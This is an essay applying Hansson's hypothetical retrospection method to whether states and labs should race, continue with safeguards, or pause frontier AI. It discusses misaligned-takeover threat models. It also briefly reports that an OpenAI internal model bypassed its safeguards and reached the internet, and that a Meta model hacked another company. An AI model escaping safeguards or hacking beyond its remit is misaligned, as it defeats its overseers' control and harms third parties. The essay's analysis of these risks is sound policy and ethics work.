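# Judging whether to race, continue or pause frontier AI development by hypothetical retrospection

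## How hypothetical retrospection works, and the choice it is applied to

Hypothetical retrospection is a method for making moral decisions when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed it in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), mostly with examples from risk management. Before deciding, the chooser imagines that one possible course of events has happened, looks back, and asks whether her decision was right given what she knew when she made it. She then does the same for other courses of events, especially those that would embarrass her. If she finds an option she could defend in all of them, she should take it.

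The decision is how fast to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nobody appears to have published an application of Hansson's method to this decision. The nearest use is in computer science, where Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into a procedure for a machine to choose among its own actions and tried it on an imagined automated library. Hansson's paper doesn't discuss AI, so any verdict on racing or pausing drawn from his rules is an inference he has not endorsed.

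### The options

A developer, a government or a group of states can face this decision, and their options differ. For example, a single company can seek a joint pause but cannot bring one about.

Accelerating, or racing, means making speed relative to rivals the main aim of AI development and removing what slows it, such as long safety tests or regulation. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on why states might still want a pause, summarizes the usual argument for racing: "If one pauses, the other races ahead."

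Continuing with safeguards means building more capable systems while testing them and holding back particular releases or training runs. Pausing alone means that one developer or state stops advancing the frontier, whatever the others do. In a joint pause, the leading developers or states stop together, with checks that each has stopped. Either kind of pause may or may not have an end date. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes an indefinite pause as one with no fixed, predictable expiry, though it need not last for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, has demanded an indefinite worldwide pause on large training runs.

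In practice the options overlap. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay. Smaller research continued in the meantime, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei said that he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. This still counts as continuing with safeguards, because Anthropic delayed one training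 run and carried on with other work. If the delay lasted two years and covered everything that advances the frontier, Anthropic would be pausing alone. OpenAI came closer to that in September, when it paused training and evaluation of capable models after an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard adds that OpenAI described this pause as having a competitive cost.

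There is no comparable example of a joint pause. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday in September. But endorsing a slower pace falls short of a stop that outsiders can check, and Amodei holds that only a law could secure wide compliance.

### The four futures

Four kinds of future matter most to the decision. One is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with aims their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) has this future in mind when he objects to companies that push "full speed ahead". He includes the possibility that the systems kill everyone.

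Adversary dominance is the future in which a hostile or authoritarian rival uses advanced AI to gain lasting power over others. The rival might do this through a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate the world.

Lost benefits are the lives, health and prosperity that people forgo because advanced AI comes late or never. In a safe transition, advanced AI arrives without takeover or domination, and people widely enjoy its benefits. Nearly everyone in the debate says they want this future.

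Any of these futures can follow any of the options, so it is at least too quick to match racing with takeover, pausing alone with dominance by a rival, and a joint pause with lost benefits. A joint pause can end in takeover if one party cheats, or if the pause ends before anyone has learnt how to control the systems it delayed. Racing can end in dominance by a rival if the leader neglects security and the rival steals the model. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters partly to make such theft harder. Racing can also end in lost benefits, since a bad accident might turn the public against the whole technology. A safe transition can follow any option too, since even reckless developers are sometimes lucky. One future can also follow another, as when ten years of lost benefits come before a safe transition or a takeover.

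So one possible future, however terrible or good, is not enough to refute or vindicate an option. Each option could lead to several futures, and the chooser needs a way to weigh them together. The standard way is expected utility, and Hansson's paper begins with his reasons for being dissatisfied with it.

### What happens to expected utility after an accident

To maximise expected utility, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. If all lives count equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die counts the same as the certain death of one person. Hansson points out that this does not allow extra weight for very large, improbable catastrophes. The calculation also leaves out whether the people at risk agreed to bear the risk and whether it falls on them fairly.

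Hansson's more unusual objection to maximising expected utility is that people abandon its reasoning once an accident has happened, which makes it an unstable strategy in practice. If expected utility were the right standard, many accidents would have a good defence: the policy was beneficial on the whole, and accidents of this kind were part of the calculation. Companies very rarely argue this way. They either admit that they should have done more or claim that someone else was responsible. Accident investigators likewise ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a repetition, not whether the accident was defensible in an expected utility calculation.

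Hansson's observation is weak evidence that the calculation gives wrong answers, because a company that has just killed people has lawyers and grieving families to think about and might keep quiet about a correct calculation. It is better evidence that people who rely on the calculation beforehand have not thought hard about what they would be prepared to say later, which is the gap Hansson wants to fill.

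Hansson does not reject expected utility either. Suppose that a country expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional, and that its aim is to reduce deaths. With so many separate accidents, chance largely evens out, and a government that left belts optional would later have to acknowledge that about 100 more people had died each year. That is a strong argument for making belts compulsory. Hansson denies that the same sort of argument applies to unique or very rare events. The arrival of AI systems that could take control from humanity looks like such an event, because there will be no series of similar cases over which good and bad luck could even out.

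### Looking back from inside a branch

Hypothetical retrospection grows out of an everyday argument, such as telling someone not to drink heavily because they will regret it the next morning. Hansson calls this the foresight argument. It works well when the consequence is more or less certain. When the consequence is uncertain, each choice has several possible courses of events after it, which he calls branches. A viewpoint is a branch together with a moment in it, from which one can look back and judge the choice.

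Regret is only a partial guide to whether a choice was wrong, however. Suppose you decline to put your savings into a high-risk company, and half a year later it has boomed and made its shareholders rich. You may well regret declining, but also think, with good reason, that it was right given what you knew. If the aim were to avoid regret, you should have bought the shares, and presumably those of every other risky company that might boom. Hansson is after a narrower kind of judgment, in which you look back and find that you already had a reason to choose differently at the time.

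This gives Hansson his main rule, the information constraint. A choice is judged by what the chooser was justified in believing when she made it. In Hansson's words, the argument must have the form "Given what I then knew", and not "Given what I now know".

Häggström gives an example in which the constraint works against a chooser for whom everything turned out well. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some doubt remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have done, but Häggström stresses that those in charge did not know that then. Whether they acted rightly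 depends on how good their grounds were at the time, not on the fact that the atmosphere survived. In the same way, a developer who raced carelessly could not defend that choice by pointing to a safe transition, and a developer who took every reasonable precaution would not have chosen wrongly merely because its systems took over anyway.

Philosophers commonly distinguish what a person ought to do given all the facts, given her own beliefs, and given her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls these the objective, subjective and prospective "oughts". The word "justified" makes Hansson's test closest to the prospective one. A chief executive who sincerely believed that a model was harmless, but had no good reason to, would fail it. It seems to follow that a developer cannot use ignorance as an excuse if a few weeks of testing would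 have removed it.

Two further remarks by Hansson make the constraint stricter than it may look. The first is that an accident gives us reason to reconsider whether we were justified in thinking it so improbable. It adds nothing to what the chooser knew, but it is a reason to examine her grounds more closely. The second comes from an earlier article, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004). Hardly anyone can keep track of all the doubts that attach to ordinary beliefs, so people treat most of those beliefs as certain for the time being, and they are right to reopen them when the stakes rise. Hansson imagines that he has opened a revolver, checked it carefully and found it empty. He may say that he knows it is unloaded and still sensibly refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. By the same reasoning, a test result that is good enough for releasing an ordinary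 software product may be too weak to justify staking the control of the world on it.

The chooser keeps her present values, just as she keeps her present knowledge. Hansson argues that these are the only moral values that bind her at the time, and that she has no reason to apply values she expects to acquire but does not yet hold. This could matter a good deal in the AI case. People who had grown up under the rule of a foreign power with overwhelming AI, or of the AI systems themselves, might be quite content with their condition. Their contentment would not excuse the decision that led to it if the chooser today thinks such a condition wrong. However, Hansson thinks it is often reasonable to take predicted changes in mere preferences into account, while admitting that the line between values and preferences is not always clear.

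The judgment covers the whole branch, including the events that led to its end state. Two branches might both reach a safe transition in the same year, but in one the developer told the public about the dangers and let outsiders check its work, while in the other it hid a series of near-disasters. Hansson's evaluator would find a large difference between them even though they end the same way. This feature is easy to lose when turning the method into a procedure for machines. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which takes up the version by Kolker and colleagues, acknowledges that this version simplifies Hansson's method by judging branches only from their endpoints and not from points along the way.

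### The alarm that never rang

The method does not demand the impossible, because the chooser may defend a decision by mentioning the branches that did not happen. Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that he uses only for a time. The building goes out of use without the alarm ever having rung. The owner can still say that the alarm was not a waste of money, because when he bought it things could have gone differently, and in some of those branches it would have saved lives.

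Now suppose there is a fire, and the owner had decided against a sprinkler system, which would have been much more effective than the alarm but also much more expensive. He may bitterly regret the decision, but he can still defend it by pointing out that a future without a fire was much more likely, and that the cost of the sprinklers would then have made other investments impossible. When he evaluates his decision from any one branch, he may use what happens in all the other branches to argue for or against it.

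Both halves of the story have counterparts in AI. If Anthropic's extra six weeks turn out to have prevented nothing, critics could call them wasted, and the company could give the answer about the alarm. That answer is good only if the company had reason, in November 2026, to think the weeks might prevent something serious. A precaution that turns out to be unneeded is not automatically justified, since otherwise no precaution could ever be excessive.

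If a developer continued with safeguards and a takeover followed, it would need the sprinkler argument. It would have to argue that takeover was improbable on the evidence of the time, and that stopping would have meant giving up too much in the more probable futures where nothing went wrong. Both claims would have to be true, and people dispute both. Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. If the evidence supports a figure like that, the developer is in a very different position from a factory owner who took a small chance of fire, and it cannot simply use his defence. A state that paused alone and fell under a rival's power would face a similar problem. It would have to show that it had good reason to think the pause was worth the danger, not just that it meant well.

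### Finding the hardest viewpoint

Nobody can examine every branch that might follow a decision, so for each option Hansson advises looking for the branch and the moment at which that option would be hardest to defend. He calls this approach refutationist, because one tries to refute an option much as a scientist tries to refute a hypothesis. A developer who favours racing should focus on the branch in which her own model escapes control after she cut short its testing. An advocate of pausing has to imagine the patient whose disease an AI system could have cured, or a rival that did not stop.

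Hypothetical retrospection involves looking for the future viewpoint from which a choice is hardest to justify. That viewpoint need not lie in the worst future, because the size of the harm is only part of what makes a choice hard to justify. Accelerating, for example, may be harder to defend after a modest disaster that everyone saw coming than after an enormous one for which there had been no evidence.

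The chooser's own later conduct belongs among the uncertainties. Kolker and colleagues report that Hansson sees no reason against drawing separate branches for the different things the chooser might go on to do, since people have imperfect control over their future actions. A company that continues with safeguards may sincerely intend to hold back any dangerous model, but release one two years later, after several competitors have emerged. It should include that branch when it makes the first decision. A government that plans a six-month pause should likewise consider the branch in which no later government dares to end it.

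Hansson expects a natural limit to how far ahead one needs to look, because the effects of a choice become less certain further into the future, and so the differences in value between branches tend to shrink. He says this of typical cases, and the choice about frontier AI may not be typical. Takeover and adversary dominance are lasting by definition, so the difference they make does not fade as the effects of a badly sited factory do. One could reply that judging them does not require looking far ahead. A viewpoint shortly after the loss of control would bring out most of the relevant considerations, though not what centuries without control would mean for later generations.

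In some of these branches, there may be nobody left to look back. For viewpoints at which the chooser is no longer around to reason, Hansson suggests in a footnote that we imagine an evaluator with the same moral standards, as an aid to thinking. This matters little for most decisions in risk management, but without it human extinction would be the one outcome from which nobody could criticise the choice.

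Finally, the chooser should compare the options in the same respects. Hansson illustrates this with a choice between 10,000 euros in a month and a lottery ticket that, in a year, gives a 50 per cent chance of 30,000 euros and otherwise nothing. After a month, the person who took the money has it, but the ticket holder doesn't yet know the result. To compare the options fairly, the chooser should look back after a year, when the outcome is known in every branch.

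Arguments about AI often break this rule. Someone who judges racing by the medicines it might produce in the next five years, and pausing by the balance of world power in thirty years, has not compared the two. If deaths from diseases that AI might have cured count against a pause, the comparison must also include any such deaths under the other options, including the branch in which racing led to an accident and then to a ban. If the chance of takeover counts against continuing, the chance of takeover after a pause must count too. Each option must also be judged against the others, so a defence of continuing that would be adequate if there were no alternative may fail if pausing was the better option.

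### The rule

Hansson gives the decision rule in words and, in a footnote he calls somewhat overexact, in symbols. Let A be the set of options and V the set of viewpoints. For an option a and a viewpoint v, the number f(a, v) is the degree to which a violates moral requirements as seen from v, which may be called the degree of unacceptability. When f(a, v) = 0, the chooser looking back from v finds that the option violated no moral requirement. The symbols allow any viewpoint for any option, but his summary in words makes it clear that one judges an option only from viewpoints at which it has been chosen, so one does not judge racing from a future in which nobody raced.

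If one or more options have f = 0 at every viewpoint, the chooser should take one of them. These options need not be equally good. Hansson requires only that the choice be morally acceptable, even if it isn't the best possible, so the chooser has some freedom among them.

Often there will be no such option. Hansson thinks that this is especially likely when the stakes are high and interests conflict. After a serious accident it is rarely right to say that enough had been done, and yet the measures that would have been enough may be so costly that they are unacceptable in the much more probable branches where no accident occurs. When every option is unacceptable from at least one viewpoint, the chooser faces a dilemma. The rule then is to find each option's largest value of f, which comes from the viewpoint where it is hardest to defend, and to take an option for which this largest value is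 smallest. Formally, one chooses an a such that, for every option a′ in A,

max f(a, v) ≤ max f(a′, v),

with each maximum running over the viewpoints v. This does not make the chosen option acceptable. The chooser has still done something that she could not fully defend if a certain branch came about; she has kept the worst of it as small as she could.

Readers who know some decision theory will be reminded of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin has a poor reputation for large practical decisions because it ignores probability. Anyone who followed it strictly would give up almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of a catastrophe. If Hansson's rule were the same, it would settle the AI question for a bad reason, by rejecting whichever option had the worst conceivable outcome, however unlikely that outcome was.

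This rule differs from maximin because f measures how wrong the choice was, given the probabilities known at the time, and not how bad the outcome is. Kolker and colleagues take an example from Hansson in which the two rules give opposite results. You can take an apple or toss a coin, which wins you a free holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Maximin selects the apple, because the worst outcome of the toss is nothing. Under hypothetical retrospection, you look back on the choice from each outcome. If you win the holiday, you have no complaint. If you lose the toss, you can still defend your decision, because you had a good chance of something worth far more than an apple. If you took the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance, so this rule selects the coin. Likewise, the fire is the worst outcome in the sprinkler example, but the decision not to buy sprinklers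 may still have a low f.

Like maximin, Hansson's rule counts only the highest number for each option in a dilemma. An option with a slight fault at twenty viewpoints therefore ranks above an option with a serious fault at one. Unlike expected utility, the rule does not add up or average the numbers across the branches.

A precaution that is useful in only one branch is easier to justify if that branch is shown to be very likely, and harder if it is shown to be unlikely. Numerical probabilities help with this judgment but are not necessary. Some events are too uncertain to be given a meaningful probability, but one can still sometimes say that one of them is more likely than another. In decision theory, the choice about frontier AI is a decision under uncertainty rather than under risk, because "risk" means that the probabilities are known. Hansson argues in his 2004 article that almost all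 real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that taking an expert's exact figure at face value is only a simplification, because experts make mistakes.

Hansson also holds that uncertainty generally widens the range of what one may permissibly do. A doctor who has solid evidence that one drug cures 80 per cent of patients like hers, and another 70 per cent, is probably obliged to prescribe the better one. If the figures are shaky, she has more freedom. He presents this as a tendency and allows that uncertainty can affect the moral situation in different directions. That qualification matters for AI, because applying the principle carelessly would mean that the less a developer knew about the dangers of its systems, the more it was allowed to do. The doctor example does not support that, since she is choosing between two reasonable treatments for her patient, not deciding whether to risk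 the lives of third parties. The developer's choice is probably closer to the revolver example.

Kolker and colleagues, who work from a book that Hansson published in 2013, report a different instruction for dilemmas, where no option is acceptable in every branch. It is to choose the option that is most acceptable in its most probable branches. This instruction and the 2007 rule can rank options differently. An option might be blameless in every likely branch but gravely wrong in one unlikely branch, even after allowing for that branch's low probability. That branch fixes the option's rank under the 2007 rule, but might hardly matter under the later instruction as they report it. The difference matters for a technology whose defenders and critics disagree mostly about a few terrible futures. The 2007 rule has the advantage of being stated exactly, and it does not let a chooser ignore a branch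 simply because others are more probable.

### What the chooser has to supply

The values of f come from the chooser's moral convictions, not from the rule. These convictions may concern consequences, duties, rights or all of them together. Hansson describes his proposal as a framework for argument and says it is not a complete moral theory. He compares it with John Rawls's theory of justice, which has two parts: a situation in which people reason about principles without knowing their own place in society, and the principles that come out of it. Hypothetical retrospection corresponds to the first part, in that it organises the reasoning. Hansson also defends some moral claims of his own, including a right not to have risks imposed on one by others, though other considerations can override it. A person could reject these claims and still use the method.

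That flexibility allowed Kolker and colleagues to run the procedure with a theory that considers only consequences, with one that forbids certain acts outright, and with both at once. It also means that two people who follow every step correctly may reach different verdicts on AI, because they disagree about whether it is worse to endanger people without their consent or to let people die whom a new medicine would have saved.

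Hypothetical retrospection judges a decision by today's knowledge and values, but Hansson argues that imagining hindsight still helps because it makes people more serious. It is easy to write "a small probability of loss of control" in a report, but harder to imagine explaining to people who have lost everything why one thought that probability worth accepting. The exercise also draws attention back to who exposed whom to the danger and who stood to gain. In short, Hansson advises risk managers to make a decision that they can defend even if an accident happens.

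He leaves open whether this also helps people agree, for lack of data. He has some hope because after real accidents people mostly agree about what should have been done, and argue about who should have done it. Agreement may be harder to reach on AI, since people who picture the same disaster still disagree about whether the right precaution was to stop or to develop frontier AI first.

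## The case for accelerating

The main argument for accelerating is that somebody will soon build AI powerful enough to dominate the rest of the world, and that a dictatorship should not be the one to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he tells Americans to assume that China will make an all-out effort to build superintelligence, and warns that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

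Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence priority rating for the supplies they need.

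The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares it to the space race and promises Americans "a new golden age of human flourishing" if they win. The plan proposes to remove regulations that hinder AI development, speed up permits for data centres and encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It also recommends research on how to control and test AI systems.

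President Trump put the point more bluntly on 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he also said that winning would help address the risks. By 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he conceded more about the dangers without changing his policy, calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he said he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) both have "globalist regulation",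 whereas Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation", which would cover strict American rules as well as international ones.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants speed for a different reason. He worries most about centralisation, whether in a government or a company. In July 2026 he wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). In an essay of 10 August, he rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power" (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). He also wrote there that any policy delaying American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American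 leadership (quoted in Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

These arguments conflict. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories locked down because he thinks China could otherwise steal their models and catch up, while Zuckerberg is releasing open-weight models that Chinese developers can simply download. Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies to gain a commanding lead, which Zuckerberg would distrust. The rest of this section mostly follows Aschenbrenner because he has the more complete argument for racing against a rival state.

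### Four assumptions

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that racing gives an actor reason to slow its competitors as well as to avoid slowing itself. The United States does both. Days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, Business Standard reports.

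The case for accelerating assumes that AGI, or something about as powerful, is feasible soon. If it were fifty years away, there would be little reason to hurry now. Expert opinion is compatible with this assumption but doesn't establish it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

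The case for accelerating also assumes that AGI gives its first possessor a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists that could do decades of military research in a few years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a gap of decades means in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the two sides were roughly equal in troops and tanks, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive and could defeat even nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find submarines that are now undetectable. The Gulf War is better evidence for a crushing victory than for lasting dominance, since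 Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

It must also matter a great deal who gets the advantage. Aschenbrenner argues that it does, because AI might make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators have depended on soldiers and police who might rebel. A ruler with robotic forces programmed for perfect obedience would not have that weakness, and AI systems could search every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and a free society can discover and correct its mistakes. His argument therefore does not rest on a claim that American values are better. If he is right, adversary dominance would be terrible even under a ruler who meant well, because nobody could correct the ruler's errors.

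The last assumption is that a rival is racing or will race. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China would race once its leaders saw what was at stake, though he did not claim it was already doing so. He argued that it had the means because it could make adequate chips, had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and could steal what it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

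Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it earlier, other things being equal. They also claim that AI progress may speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research themselves (an "intelligence explosion"), in which case AGI and the advantage it brings may be closer than they look.

The remaining claim is that acceleration may help safety. Research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend, may depend on having advanced systems. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems might also do some of the research. On this view, a slowdown delays safety research as well as the dangers it addresses. The claim is plausible, but it supports building advanced systems more than it supports racing, because researchers gain little from a powerful model if they have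 only three weeks to study it before the next one arrives.

### Why racing looks best whatever the rival does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how the situation looks to someone who accepts the four assumptions. In the table, each of two countries either races or holds back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
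| **A holds back** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Suppose you govern country A. If country B holds back, you get 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, because you alone then gain the decisive advantage. If B races, you get 0 by holding back, because B will dominate you, and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for you whatever B does. B's government can reason the same way, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

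The two authors stress that only the order of the numbers matters. The table doesn't mean that racing alone is twice as good as racing together, and one cannot multiply its entries by probabilities to find out how much risk is worth taking.

Racing dominates because 4 is greater than 3 and 2 is greater than 0, but both comparisons depend on how dangerous racing is. If a race between the two countries was likely enough to end in a misaligned takeover, a government might rank it below being dominated by the other. The 2 and the 0 would then swap, and the best reply to a racing rival would be to hold back. This would resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. The probability of takeover therefore helps determine whether racing is the best strategy, so an advocate of racing cannot leave takeover as a separate problem for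 after the race.

Aschenbrenner thinks the hope of a safety treaty is "fanciful", even if both sides would be better off holding back together. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lead could decide which country dominated the other, so each would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was cheating. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could gain much from secretly building a few more. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept common safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

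### From national interest to a moral defence

The payoff table shows what is good for each country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this self-interested argument for racing from the claim that a country morally ought to race, which requires that its victory be much better for the world, at least if everyone's interests count. They criticize the self-interested argument because it assumes less, but they think the same criticism works against the moral one.

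Only the moral version answers Hansson's question, because he asks whether the chooser violated moral requirements. A government that looked back and said "it was in our interest" would be giving a reason, perhaps a good one, since governments have special duties to their own citizens. But China could give the same reason based on the same payoff table. The table also leaves out the billions of people who live in neither country, whom a misaligned takeover would kill or subjugate too.

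Much of the official American case is about national interest. The White House describes global technological dominance as "a national security imperative" and speaks mainly of benefits to Americans. The USCC warns that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour. These become moral reasons only if one adds that the rest of the world would be safer or freer under American leadership.

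Aschenbrenner also makes a moral argument for American leadership. He thinks that democracies are more likely to let different ways of life flourish and that only American leadership could stop dangerous weapons from spreading. He comes close to identifying a weakness in this argument when he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it difficult to resist using it to crush opposition and impose a plan on humanity. That would include American presidents and the heads of AI companies. The moral argument therefore requires the winner to remain under democratic control after gaining the means to escape it, and a plan to win the race does not by itself provide for that.

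### Looking back from a misaligned takeover

Racing is hardest to defend, or close to it, in the branch where an American president chose in 2026 to accelerate and, some years later, AI systems built by an American company took lasting control. In that branch, she has to justify her choice under the information constraint.

Her best defence would go roughly like this. A hostile government could have built the same systems, and she had good reason to think it would not stop if America did. Whichever country came first could have ruled the other permanently, and that government had shown how it treated people in its power. If America had held back, the danger of takeover would have remained, because the rival's systems could have escaped control just as America's did, after less public criticism and perhaps less testing. An agreement would have been better than a race, but nobody could have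 checked whether both sides were keeping it, and whoever cheated would have won everything. So she tried to gain a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, which competent people had told her, reasonably but wrongly, would probably succeed.

This defence is serious, and its most effective part is the claim that holding back would not have prevented the takeover. She only has to show that racing added little to a danger that existed anyway, not that racing was safe.

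How much added takeover risk she could accept depends on how much racing reduced the risk of adversary dominance. Suppose that racing lowered the probability of dominance by *d* percentage points and raised the probability of takeover by *t* points, and that takeover is *k* times as bad as dominance. If she considered only these two harms, weighted by their probabilities, racing would be worth it when *d* > *k* × *t*. With invented figures, if takeover is five times as bad and racing made it three points more likely, racing would have to make dominance more than fifteen points less likely. Hansson would not decide by such a calculation alone, and this one also leaves out the benefits of earlier AI. But an accelerator whose case failed even this test would need some other strong reason to race.

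The defence therefore depends on four factual claims having been justified in 2026. The first is that the rival was likely to carry on whatever America did, and to gain something close to lasting dominance if America held back. The second is that racing would add little to the risk of takeover. The third is that America's lead would be long enough to be useful for safety, and that the country could be expected to use it that way. The fourth is that no other option offered most of the same protection at less risk. This last claim is easy to miss in the payoff table, which gives holding back as the only alternative to racing and leaves out continuing with safeguards.

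Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months at the critical moment to get further assurances of safety. He thinks a two-year lead would be enough to manage the dangers, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. But according to Axios, Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that intervention is dangerous, especially when leads can be measured in weeks. If American leads are that short, Aschenbrenner's own reasoning implies that a race would be reckless. His supporters could answer that the country should race harder until it has a two-year lead, but they would need to explain why the rival would not speed up too.

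Even with a long lead, someone would have to decide to use it to slow down. A government that had spent years removing whatever slowed AI development might find it hard to order a six-month delay when it was close to winning. The president should have considered the branch in which the government never orders that delay before she began accelerating.

She would also struggle to claim that nobody had warned her of the danger, because the supporters of racing had done so themselves. The White House plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", which can make a system's behaviour hard to predict. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion. In his summary of another chapter, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he calls reliable control of much smarter AI systems an unsolved problem. He warns that failure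 "could easily be catastrophic", though he considers the problem solvable. Dubach's later review of his predictions, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, argues that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened that optimism.

These admissions do not refute the defence. Someone who knew the risk, funded research to reduce it and judged dominance by a dictatorship to be the greater danger is in a better position than someone who never examined the risk. But the admissions do rule out the simpler defence that takeover was one of the things that "won't happen". Trump might sincerely have believed that in September 2026, but under the information constraint what matters is whether he had good grounds. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by then leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for the sake of safety. Company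 leaders can be self-interested, as Trump and his allies suggested, but that is a reason to check their claims with people who have nothing to gain, not a good reason to assume the claims are false.

Zuckerberg would face a similar question about his own company. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his August essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Hacking one company is far from a takeover, so he could reasonably deny that the incident proved the larger danger. He could also mention that the essay gave Meta's independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases. But he could hardly claim he had no warning that models might do serious things their makers did not want.

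### If racing ends well

Suppose instead that America races, wins, and shares the benefits widely, and no AI system escapes control. Supporters of racing would say that events had proved them right. They would be partly right, because a good outcome is evidence about how dangerous racing was, though weaker evidence than one might think.

A single safe transition is only weak evidence that racing carried a low risk, because a safe outcome can be likely even when the risk is high. Suppose someone is evenly torn between a view on which racing carries a 2 per cent risk of takeover and one on which it carries a 40 per cent risk. After seeing a safe transition, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. A takeover would be much stronger evidence, and should lower that confidence from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

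If accelerators had no good grounds in 2026 for believing that the risk was 2 per cent, later conclusive proof of that figure would not vindicate them, just as the first nuclear test is not vindicated by its failure to ignite the atmosphere. People who survived a reckless race could still complain that they had been put in danger, so racing might have a degree of unacceptability above zero even when judged after a safe transition.

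The information constraint can also protect a decision to accelerate from criticism in hindsight. If, after a safe transition, archives showed that China had never intended to race, that alone would not make the American decision wrong, as long as the evidence available in 2026 had justified the fear that China would race.

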